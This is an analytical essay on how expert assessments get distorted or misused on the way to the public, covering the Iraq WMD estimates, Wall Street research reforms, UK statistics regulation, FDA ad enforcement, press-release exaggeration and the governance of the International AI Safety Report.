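Intelligence analysts are more exposed than food scientists, because they work for the people who will use their assessments and outsiders cannot read them. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a secret National Intelligence Estimate, their joint and most authoritative form of assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released a public version. After the war the government declassified parts of the original, and the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the two versions.

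| Subject | Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Biological agents | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq has some and could deliver them, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
| Chemical agents | "We assess" that production has resumed | production has resumed |
| When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons | "low confidence" in any answer | missing |
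| Disagreement between agencies | dissents by the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force | "most analysts" |

One of the missing dissents came from the Energy Department, which employs the US government's specialists in uranium enrichment. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for enriching uranium, but the department thought they were for something else. Readers who saw only the phrase "most analysts" could not tell that the department with the relevant expertise disagreed.

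The public text kept some doubt about Iraq's chemical weapons. Carnegie quotes its sentence on them only as far as the claim that Iraq was making them again. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* gives the rest, which describes the agents as "probably including mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX". The classified text expressed doubt about whether Iraq was producing such weapons at all, but the public text expressed doubt only about which ones. This kind of change is easy to miss when checking a summary, because the word "probably" is still there.

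Some of the cuts made Iraq look less threatening, since the public version also lost an estimate that Iraq had stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents and a judgement that it had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Carnegie's researchers still thought the cuts raised the sense of threat overall, and the Senate's intelligence committee agreed that removing the caveats had turned assessments into statements of fact. The senators concluded, in a passage reproduced by Global Policy Forum, that the paper "misrepresented" the agencies' judgements to the public.

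Researchers later found a reason why the paper read so little like a summary. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados published a draft of the paper from July 2002, two months before Congress insisted on an estimate, so the draft could not have been a summary of that estimate.

Restoring every caveat would not have made the estimate right, either. The Senate committee found that the estimate's main judgements were overstated or went beyond the underlying intelligence reports (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. A faithful public version would have shown Congress that the agencies were unsure and divided, which might have changed some votes, but it would still have included the judgement that Iraq probably had the weapons.

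### Iraq's weapons: the British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002. In this case the assessors were in charge of the drafting, led by John Scarlett, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). The JIC brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials to agree assessments for ministers, and the government presented the dossier as the JIC's work.

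The dossier's best-known statement was that Iraq could deploy some of its chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. This came from a JIC assessment of 9 September, written for military planners. A commander preparing for an invasion should assume the worst about the enemy's weapons, so the assessment contained what the later official review called "precautionary judgements". According to that review, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the dossier's drafters shortened these judgements, ran separate points together and dropped the caveats. The dossier did not mention that the intelligence came from a single source and concerned battlefield munitions, and some newspapers took the statement to be about missiles.

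During the drafting, defence intelligence staff suggested adding "intelligence suggests" to the sentence, but the drafters did not do so. Alastair Campbell, the prime minister's director of communications, pointed out that the main text said "may" where the summary was firmer, and Scarlett replied that the drafters had tightened the language. Tony Blair then wrote in the foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

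Blair later appointed a committee under Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, to look into the intelligence. The resulting *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), or Butler Review, compared the JIC's assessments with the underlying intelligence to check whether the JIC had evaluated it properly, and used policy papers to establish what the government had done with it. It found no deliberate distortion. The dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them, and Butler considered it a "serious weakness" that the JIC's warnings about those limits were not clear enough (quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy). He thought Blair had made matters worse by describing the intelligence to the House of Commons as "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (PBS, 2004).

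The review also found that a secret report important to the dossier never reached the defence intelligence experts best able to judge it. Butler accepted that the source needed protection but still thought it wrong to leave the experts out, and the Iraq Inquiry later cited this part of his review. Restricting access for security reasons is normal, but in this case it also excluded the people most likely to object.

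Butler's main structural recommendation was to separate the two kinds of document. Butler thought publishing the dossier under the JIC's authority had been a mistake, because readers gave the intelligence more weight than it could bear, and recommended that the government and the JIC keep their roles distinct, perhaps by issuing two papers. Butler also wanted the committee's chair to be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", as the Acronym Institute reported. John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, agreed, describing arranging evidence into an argument for ministers as a fundamentally different task from assessing it.

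This is close to the Red Book's distinction, but the threat was unusual. Most firewalls protect assessors from politicians who want to suppress or soften what they write, whereas Blair's government wanted the JIC's name behind a different document. Because the committee lent its authority to that document, nobody had to rewrite its secret assessments, which kept their careful language throughout.

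### Standards for analysts, and a dismissal

Congress responded to the failures over Iraq with a 2004 law that created a Director of National Intelligence and required analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. In 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, and revised it in 2015. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier assessments. They must also express uncertainty in fixed terms, so that "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The IPCC defines the same words differently, so officials who read both kinds of report have to keep track of which definitions apply. The directive also tells analysts not to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement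 in the same sentence.

These rules would have caught most of the changes in the table above if the agencies had applied them to the public paper. The rules came under a different kind of pressure in 2025. In March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. His legal case rested on the claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, concluded in a memo of 7 April that Venezuela's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The memo recorded that FBI analysts partly disagreed.

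An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, had pressed the analysts to rework their assessment. Emails that later reached the press showed that the aide wanted to keep the document from being used against Gabbard or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion. The memo became public on 5 May through a freedom of information request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

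The standards worked for the text of the memo, which stated its judgement with "probably", included the disagreement and survived an attempt to change it. But the directive governs how analysts write. It does not protect them from the director, who runs the council and also advises the president. A new director may reasonably want to choose her own senior staff, and an acting chair has little claim to the job. Still, the dismissal came days after the memo embarrassed the White House, so it was bound to look like a punishment, and the next chair will know about it. Government staff who test AI models face the same problem if they answer to the White House.

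An analyst who fears dismissal can comply with every clause of Directive 203 and still choose "roughly even chance" over "unlikely".

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

In the 1990s the big American investment banks employed analysts who told investors which shares to buy, and bankers who earned fees by helping the companies those analysts covered sell shares. The bankers had a say in the analysts' pay. The case against Merrill Lynch included an allegation that its published reports on five internet companies contradicted its analysts' negative private views of them (NYU Law, 2025). By 2000 analysts at banks and brokerages were issuing as many as 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell".

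In April 2003 ten banks settled with regulators for about $1.4 billion, without admitting or denying the charges, and two more did so in 2004. Of the precedents here, this one most resembles an AI company's own risk report, because the analysts who rated companies and the bankers who sold services to them worked for the same firm, and the firm meant to keep both. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists the terms. The banks had to put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments, with a chaperone present when the two sides needed to talk. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, performance reviews or choice of companies to cover, and analysts could not help pitch for business. The banks also had to publish each analyst's past ratings and, for five years, supply customers with research from independent firms.

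*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations from before and after the new rules. Before the rules, analysts whose bank had recently handled a company's share sale were more likely than others to recommend the shares, but this difference disappeared afterwards. Optimistic ratings also became rarer and more informative to investors.

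However, neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative to investors, and recommendations became less informative overall. Researchers usually measure informativeness by how much a share price moves when an analyst changes a rating. Many banks had also replaced a five-step rating scale with a three-step one, which gives analysts fewer ways to express mild doubt. Kadan and colleagues also found a sign of bias among analysts with a business tie to a company, who no longer praised it more than other analysts did but were still reluctant to criticise it.

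*Securities Research* (2012), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Five of the six that examined optimism found that it had fallen. The evidence on usefulness was mixed. Three of four studies found that investors learned no more from the recommendations than before, or learned less, and the fourth found that they learned more. Some of the fall in optimism would have happened without the reforms. The ratio of "buy" to "sell" ratings fell from its peak to about 3 to 1 by June 2003, but it began falling in mid-2000, when internet shares collapsed, two years before the first rules. Better evidence for the reforms is that "buy" ratings later fell more sharply at the banks in the settlement than elsewhere.

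An investment manager told the auditors that research had become more independent "but not necessarily better". This is unsurprising, because removing a reason to mislead does not give analysts more time, better data or better judgement. Banks may also spend less on research that no longer helps them win business.

The auditors also heard how people could get around the rules. Analysts' pay could still depend on the whole bank's profits, to which the bankers contributed heavily, and an analyst could always meet a banker outside the office. At one bank, a system for blocking messages between the two departments failed for almost nine months.

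In 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us invited ten banks to compete for the job of running a planned share sale. It asked to hear separately from each bank's analyst, to make sure that the analyst's view of the company's value matched the bankers'. All ten banks complied, including seven that were parties to the earlier settlement. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, fined the ten a total of $43.5 million in 2014, although the sale never went ahead. Bankers could no longer order analysts to support their valuation, but in this case a customer pressed the analysts to do so.

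The terms of the settlement no longer bind the banks. A court dropped some of them in 2010, after other rules had replaced them. FINRA adopted a broader rule for the whole industry in 2015, and the banks then asked the courts to end the remaining terms. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records the commission's consent to ending them on 5 December 2025. A federal judge in New York granted Merrill Lynch's request eleven days later.

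Arthur Levitt, a former chair of the SEC, objected to the decision in the Wall Street Journal, chiefly because it ended the chaperone requirement. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended it in *Time to Move On*. He argues that the 2015 rule covers more than 250 firms instead of a handful, still keeps bankers away from analysts' pay and drafts, and requires firms to maintain barriers between bankers and analysts. Firms may still choose to use chaperones. Cook adds that the settlement did not stop the banks it covered from misbehaving over Toys "R" Us. He was defending his own organisation's rulebook, but he seems to be right on the main point, and a rule for the whole industry is harder to escape than a court order against twelve banks. However, ending the chaperone requirement removed the part of the settlement that banks could not interpret for themselves.

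Small investors may have gained least from the settlement. Twenty years later, Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* described a new study that found large institutions had benefited from the analysts' improved recommendations and retail investors had not.

### Where the pressure went

| Separation | Pressure it stopped | Pressure that went around it |
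|---|---|---|
| EFSA and the Commission | officials editing a scientific opinion | company wording in a national draft; politicians using the opinion as cover |
| US estimate on Iraq, 2002 | removal of dissents and caveats from the secret text | a public paper with its own origins |
| JIC and the British government, 2002 | rewriting of the secret assessments | use of the committee's name on the government's case |
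| National Intelligence Council, 2025 | a changed conclusion | dismissal of the acting chair |
| Analysts and bankers | bankers setting pay and ratings | clients' requests; pay tied to the whole bank's profits; reluctance to criticise |

The table omits the British ministry of agriculture because it did not separate assessors from interested parties. In the other cases, separation mostly stopped one group from dictating to another, as intended. It failed where the assessors depended on the interested party for something else, such as raw material, their jobs or a share of the profits. If an AI company moved its safety testers into a separate department, they would still hold its shares and test only the models it gave them.

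The bank rules also had a regulator that kept checking compliance, which the others lacked. Between 2005 and 2010 FINRA examined firms' compliance with the research rules 791 times and found some fault in 309 cases, most of them minor. Nobody was inspecting the Joint Intelligence Committee in September 2002, and Butler's review came out sixteen months after the invasion of Iraq.

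## Correcting misuse after publication

A correction made while people are still arguing about a claim does more good than Butler's review did. In Britain, a statistics regulator can contradict a minister within days, and in the United States, a federal agency regulates what drug companies say about their products. Assessors can also defend their own findings if they have prepared to do so.

### The UK Statistics Authority

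Parliament set up the UK Statistics Authority under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 to promote and safeguard official statistics that "serve the public good". Its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, looks at how government bodies produce their figures and how politicians use them. It cannot fine a minister or order a retraction, and it responds to misuse mainly by publishing letters.

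The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Raise an issue* explains how the office handles complaints about the misuse of statistics. Anyone can complain, and staff also look for misuse. They aim to acknowledge a complaint within one working day, then check whether it falls within their remit and how urgent it is. They usually ask the department's analysts or the politician's office about the figure before reaching a judgement, involve the chair of the UK Statistics Authority where appropriate, and decide whether to publish. They handle most cases privately, but go public when people are likely to be misled on an important matter, especially if a minister or MP is responsible or the misuse has happened before. Between 2019 and July 2023 the office closed half its cases within 17 days, but one in ten took more than 40.

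Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Our Interventions Policy*, an accurate statement is misleading if it conveys something that "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". This covers a minister who quotes only the convenient end of a range. The office's staff ignore small misquotations and concentrate on errors that could change a reasonable person's conclusion.

The office normally leaves scientific research to peer reviewers. But when a government cites research in public, the office expects ministers to make it available and explain its uncertainty. A British minister who quoted an unpublished AI test result would fall short of that standard.

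### £350 million a week

During the 2016 referendum on EU membership, the Leave campaign's bus carried the slogan "We send the EU £350 million a week". The number was an official statistic, the UK's gross contribution for 2014. But Britain had a rebate, which was deducted before any money left the country, and some of the rest came back as support for farming and research. Andrew Dilnot, who then chaired the UK Statistics Authority, pointed out the problem with the gross figure in April 2016, two months before the vote, but the campaign kept using it.

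In September 2017 Boris Johnson, by then Foreign Secretary, wrote in the Telegraph that after leaving the EU, Britain would "take back control of roughly £350m per week", and that it would be a fine thing if a lot of the money went to the National Health Service. Dilnot's successor, Norgrove (2017), replied that weekend in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to Foreign Secretary*. He told Johnson that he had confused gross and net contributions and had assumed that Britain would not replace the EU's payments to farmers and scientists, and called the claim "a clear misuse of official statistics".

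Johnson replied the same day in *FS letter to Sir David Norgrove 17 September 2017*, accusing Norgrove of "wilful distortion" and asking him to withdraw the charge. He argued that he had written about control of the money, not how much would be spare. The EU decided what to spend in Britain, he said, and the rebate depended on the consent of other members. As mayor of London he had persuaded the European Commission to put £8 million into a cable car, but the decision had been the Commission's. The Spectator's *Why is the UK's supposedly impartial statistics watchdog joining the Boris bashing?* (2017) insisted that every word of Johnson's article was accurate.

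Johnson had a point, since Norgrove had described the article as being about money for extra public spending, and Johnson had worded his claim more carefully than that. But the £350 million included a rebate that Britain never handed over, so Britain could not take back control of that money. Full Fact's *£350 million EU claim "a clear misuse of official statistics"* (2017) put the right figure nearer £250 million. A reader who sees £350 million in one sentence and the health service in the next will probably connect them.

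In January 2018 Johnson went further and told the Guardian that the figure on the bus had been too low. Keir Starmer, then an opposition MP, complained to the Authority. Norgrove replied within three days in *Letter to Keir Starmer* (2018), repeating that the UK never sent the full gross sum and noting that Johnson now thought only "about half" of it might be available for public services. So Johnson had given up the strongest reading of the slogan but kept the number. The dispute did his career no obvious harm, and he became prime minister in July 2019.

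The letter did make the regulator better known. Ten days later, one of its staff reported in Nesta's *Standing up to misuse of statistics in a post truth world* that more people were getting in touch with their own concerns. For the 2019 general election, the office checked the main parties' manifestos for figures it had already criticised. It concluded from that election that it needed to intervene faster. The Office for Statistics Regulation's later conference talk, *To mislead or not to mislead*, explained why preventing misuse works better than fighting it afterwards.

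### Drug advertising in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a label for each prescription drug, stating what the drug is for, what the trials found and what the risks are. Whatever the company tells doctors or patients must be consistent with the label and balance benefits with risks, and the FDA can penalize companies that break these rules. The label therefore serves as an underlying report that the company cannot rewrite on its own. AI developers write their own system cards, so regulators have no approved text to check their advertising against.

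Drug companies must send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it. The agency's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion reviews some of this material, mostly after the public has seen it. If the office finds a problem, it can send an untitled letter asking the company to stop. In more serious cases it can send a warning letter, which threatens court action and usually asks the company to send a correction to the people who received the original claim. This is more than the UK Statistics Authority asks of a minister. Misleading promotion makes a drug legally "misbranded", so the government can seize it or prosecute the company. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3 billion, partly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, a use the FDA had not approved.

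The office judges the overall impression an advertisement leaves. *Gimme Shelter*, by the law firm AGG, warns that technically accurate statements can still break the rules if the presentation exaggerates benefits or plays down risks, and the firm's *Don't Stop Me Now* adds that fine print doesn't help. According to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), the FDA recently alleged that the website for Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal, contained false or misleading statements. In July 2026 the office objected to claims about convenience in a video for a cystic fibrosis drug.

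It is hard to tell how well companies comply, because the number of letters the FDA sends about drug advertising depends heavily on how hard it is looking for violations. It sent five from January to 8 September 2025, according to ProPharma's *FDA's Crackdown on Drug Advertising*, and 61 on 9 September alone, according to EMARKETER's *FDA Drug Ad Enforcement Surged in 2025* (2026). King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* counted 74 letters to manufacturers for the whole year, 64 of them untitled. The agency sent 18 in the first half of 2026, already more than in the last three years of the Biden administration combined, according to GRIP's *FDA maintains aggressive pace on drug-ad enforcement in 2026*.

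Advertisements can't have become so much worse overnight. The administration had decided on a crackdown, so the small number of letters in earlier years is poor evidence that companies were following the rules. The later letters are also imperfect evidence of violations. Industry lawyers such as Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, suspect that the agency is padding its numbers with "filler". Cope, Griffin and Cho (2026), in *FDA's Crackdown On Drug Ads Conflicts With Precedent*, argue that the campaign departs from precedent. These lawyers work for the companies that receive the letters, but an untitled letter is only an allegation.

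### What goes into the press release

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggeration. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked where it starts. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three things that went beyond the paper: advice to readers, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from animal or laboratory studies. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale that ranks "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

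Each type of exaggeration appeared in 33% to 40% of the relevant releases, and the news stories mostly followed the release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. These are odds of about 4.3 and 0.2, which give an odds ratio of about 20.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims and animal studies held up, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was faulty, because it classed a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration.

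| Type of exaggeration | News exaggerated when the release did, 2011 | News exaggerated when it did not, 2011 | When the release did, 2014–15 | When it did not, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| People from non-human studies | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

Exaggeration didn't seem to increase news coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of press releases that exaggerated a causal claim got into the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so the question isn't settled. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility for exaggeration on the scientists, who normally approve the release.

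These studies show that errors in press releases and news stories occur together, but not that one causes the other. A press officer and a journalist might independently make the same mistake when reading a paper. To test for a causal link, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 releases. They assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could establish a cause. The third group got both suggestions, and for the control group they suggested only a synonym for an irrelevant word. Press officers could refuse the changes. The team then checked 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to.

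Most comparisons between the assigned groups found no detectable difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the team had tried to change the wording and in 52% when it had not, a small but statistically significant difference. The main claims in the text matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of stories, which was not a detectable difference. Stories mentioned whether the study could establish a cause 15% of the time with the suggestion and 10% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

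The trial's null results are hard to interpret. Press officers had already become more cautious before it began, perhaps because of the 2014 study or because they knew researchers were watching, and they turned down many of the suggestions. Among releases on observational studies, 91% of the main claims in the treated groups were cautious, compared with 82% in the others, so there was little contrast between the groups.

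Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final wording, regardless of their assigned group. This comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, since careful press officers may differ from careless ones in other ways. The differences were much larger than in the randomised comparison. For observational studies, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, against 34% when it did not. A separate sentence about causation appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and almost never otherwise. The team found no sign in either analysis that cautious releases got less coverage.

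Even on the favourable reading, four out of five stories dropped the separate caveat. Stories kept cautious wording much more often when it was part of the main claim. An assessor with one limitation to get across should probably put it in the headline sentence.

Since 2013, the IPCC has similarly published a short list of headline statements copied from its approved summary, so journalists can quote a sentence that already includes its confidence level. This is sensible, though there is little evidence on how often newspapers quote the statements in full. The UN panel did the reverse in its "unravelling" press release.

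### Passive smoking, 1998

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), spent ten years on a European study of lung cancer in people who had never smoked, comparing 650 patients with 1,542 healthy people. Non-smokers married to smokers were about 16% more likely to develop the disease (relative risk 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.44). The interval includes a relative risk of 1, meaning no difference, so the result was not statistically significant by itself. But the best estimate was an increase, and it agreed with earlier studies.

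Tobacco companies had been preparing for years for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) study of second-hand smoke. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reconstructs their campaign from internal documents that the companies had to release after lawsuits in the US. In 1993 Philip Morris set out to delay the study, influence the wording of its conclusions and weaken its effect on regulation. The whole study cost $2 million. Philip Morris planned to spend that much on its campaign in 1994 alone, and up to $4 million on research, according to The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*.

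The WHO expert committee report *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) adds that the industry rehearsed the release of IARC's study in April 1996 and held a workshop on its response that September. Consultants who often hid their industry ties lobbied the investigators to adjust the results downwards. IARC considered the proposed adjustments, rejected them and published its analysis unchanged.

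The tobacco industry had more success with the press. In early 1998, before the full paper was ready, IARC put a short abstract of the results in its biennial report, with no explanation for lay readers. WHO's own tobacco programme didn't know it was coming. British American Tobacco said in a press release that the risk was "either non-existent or too small to be measured at a meaningful level". On 8 March the Sunday Telegraph ran the headline "Passive smoking doesn't cause cancer – official" and accused WHO of withholding the study. Both the company and the newspaper treated a result too uncertain to prove harm as evidence that there was none.

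WHO answered the next day with a release headed "Passive smoking does cause lung cancer, do not let them fool you". It denied suppressing anything, gave the 16% figure and explained that the study was too small for statistical significance. The rebuttal was quick, but WHO had been unable to comment properly when the story broke, and newspapers in several countries had already printed it.

In the newspaper column *A whiff of risk*, Sullum objected that WHO's headline, like the Telegraph's, went beyond the evidence. He was right about this one study, which could not settle the question on its own. But WHO was relying on the whole body of research, including a 1997 analysis that pooled about 40 studies. In 2002, an IARC group that reviewed the evidence formally concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer. Still, the headline would have been harder to attack if WHO had written that the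 study agreed with earlier evidence of harm.

The expert committee thought the main mistake came before the rebuttal. It advised IARC and WHO to consider holding back results until the full report was ready, to keep each other informed, and to prepare for misrepresentation. The companies had prepared for the full paper, and the results IARC released before it were easier to attack.

### How far corrections reach

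Gray (1998), in *Secondhand-smoke story goes up in flames*, followed the Telegraph story to Canada, where the same owner controlled many newspapers. The Ottawa Citizen ran it on the front page under the headline "No harm from secondhand smoke". The day before, a lawyer for a non-smokers' group had told the paper's reporter that the story was wrong and had offered a scientific review and a WHO official's phone number, but none of this appeared beside the article. The Citizen ran a follow-up with the critics' objections a day later and printed several angry letters, but it published no retraction and did not report WHO's response. Its editor told Gray he had considered the response a predictable defensive reaction. The Province, in British Columbia, printed neither letters nor a retraction.

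So a Citizen reader who missed the follow-up may have seen only the false version. The tobacco industry also kept using the claim. British American Tobacco sent the article to a newspaper in Bangladesh that refused cigarette advertisements, and Philip Morris prepared testimony for American regulators that relied on the same misreading.

Research on fact-checking has found the same gap on a larger scale. The political scientists Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tracked the web browsing of about 2,500 Americans around the 2016 presidential election and found that fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read the false stories. People may follow a health scare or an AI warning more closely than an election, but a regulator's letter on a government website probably has an even smaller audience than a fact-checking site.

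People may keep relying on a false claim even after they have seen it corrected. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, volunteers read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many volunteers remembered the correction but still brought up the paint and gas when asked to explain the fire. They did so less often when the reports offered another cause, such as arson. Corrections seem to work better when they replace the false account with a true one. WHO's rebuttal did this by giving the 16% figure. In his letter to Boris Johnson, Norgrove said the £350 million figure was wrong but did not give the correct one.

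In October 2018, two and a half years after Dilnot's first letter, a survey for King's College London found that 42% of people who had heard the £350 million claim still believed it, while 36% thought it false. Nobody knows how many would have believed it without the letters.

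## International scientific reports on AI

Corrections reach few of the people who heard the original claim, so it matters a lot who controls an assessment before it is published. Two international bodies now assess AI for governments. One scientist makes the final decisions on the text of the International AI Safety Report, while 40 experts make them jointly for the UN panel's reports. Governments commission and fund both and appear with the authors at their launches, but they don't vote on the text.

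### One chair with the last word

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK government commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The chair decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the content, including the final wording. Each government at the summit could nominate one person to an advisory panel, and the UN, the EU and later the OECD also sent nominees. The panel meets at least twice per report to comment on drafts. A secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits. The writers must stay neutral on policy and may not recommend any.

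When advisers disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. The advisers then see a nearly final version, and any who still object can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. They cannot have anything removed from the report, whereas a government that objects to a sentence in an IPCC report can get it removed.

Having one person in charge makes the report quick to change. The first full edition was finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio, the report's chair, had thought out of reach. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) therefore opens with a signed note from him warning that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks. A plenary of governments could hardly have agreed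 on such a note in a few weeks. But the note relied on OpenAI's own early results, and Bengio had to add that nobody outside the company had any information on o3's real-world capabilities. The rules require authors to acknowledge limits like this one, but only the chair enforces them.

The rules also don't specify how a chair is appointed or removed. In the foreword to the interim edition, Bengio wrote that the UK government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence had been important to him. A later government could drop that commitment, though it survived the change of governing party in July 2024, when the new ministers kept both the report and its chair.

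### Ireland's two notes

One adviser, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, has used the right to dissent. The May 2024 interim edition of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes two notes from Seoighe in a section called "Differing views". Seoighe thought the report's tone "excessively negative" and objected in the second note that the report left out an assessment of human rights.

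The notes of dissent didn't change the main text, but they showed outsiders that the advisers had not all agreed. The 2025 and 2026 editions have no section for such notes, though an adviser could also have dissented in a footnote. The dispute rules covered only the interim edition and the first full one, and the government was to review them before any further report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an advisory panel that "provided technical feedback only", and writers who took up comments where they thought it appropriate. The paper's account of the process doesn't mention printed dissent, so a reader of the 2026 edition can't tell whether every adviser was content with it or whether nobody offered them the chance to disagree in print.

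### Advising, backing and endorsing

Many of the advisers are officials. The panel list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, from July 2025, includes staff of ministries in Kenya, New Zealand and Türkiye, the chief scientific adviser of the British department responsible for AI, and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony. Besides commenting on drafts, the advisers are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. This should help the report reach the right ministries, but it also makes a government that nominated an adviser appear to agree with the report.

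People close to the International AI Safety Report have made it look more widely agreed than it is, probably without meaning to, through small changes in how they describe it. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the governments behind it. Yet Bommasani (2025), who helped write the first full edition, described it in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* as having "the endorsement of 30 nations". The press release for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, called the report "backed by" a panel that had given only technical feedback. It also credited more than 100 independent experts as authors, whereas Bengio and colleagues count a writing team of just over 30 and more than 100 people who guided the work.

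The count of countries has a similar problem. For the 2025 edition, Bengio thanked nominees of "30 countries", plus the OECD, the EU and the UN. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put the number of countries at 29 on the chair's website, and the missing one is the United States. But the 2026 edition has nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", and anyone skimming that phrase would think the number had gone up.

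### Forewords, scope and staff

A UK minister and a minister from the country hosting the next AI summit sign a foreword to each edition of the International AI Safety Report. In 2025, Peter Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". In 2026, the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, hoped that shared understanding would "enable adoption". India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that fair access to computing power and responsible openness of AI models were essential. These are policy positions, although the report itself takes none. Vaishnaw also wrote that the edition reviewed the concentration of power, but it has no section on that subject.

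The forewords do limited harm because they are signed, so anyone can see that a politician wrote them. They may even help, since Narayan called the report an essential tool for policymakers and would now find it awkward to dismiss its findings.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report had separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the worldwide gap in AI research. None of these has its own section in the 2026 edition, which its chair, Yoshua Bengio, narrowed to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He said that careful analysis is most valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is highest, and that the UN panel would cover the wider issues. The foreword mentions "extensive consultation" but does not name the people consulted.

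These reasons may well fully explain the narrower scope. Bletchley was a summit about frontier AI, and a shorter list of risks allows a better treatment of each. But the choice has consequences that checking individual sentences would not reveal. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition gets a good account of AI and biological weapons but very little on biased decisions or data centres' energy use. The UN panel has since covered those subjects, but briefly. The 2025 edition spent about ten pages on the environment alone, while the main text of the panel's first report covers all its subjects in about 35.

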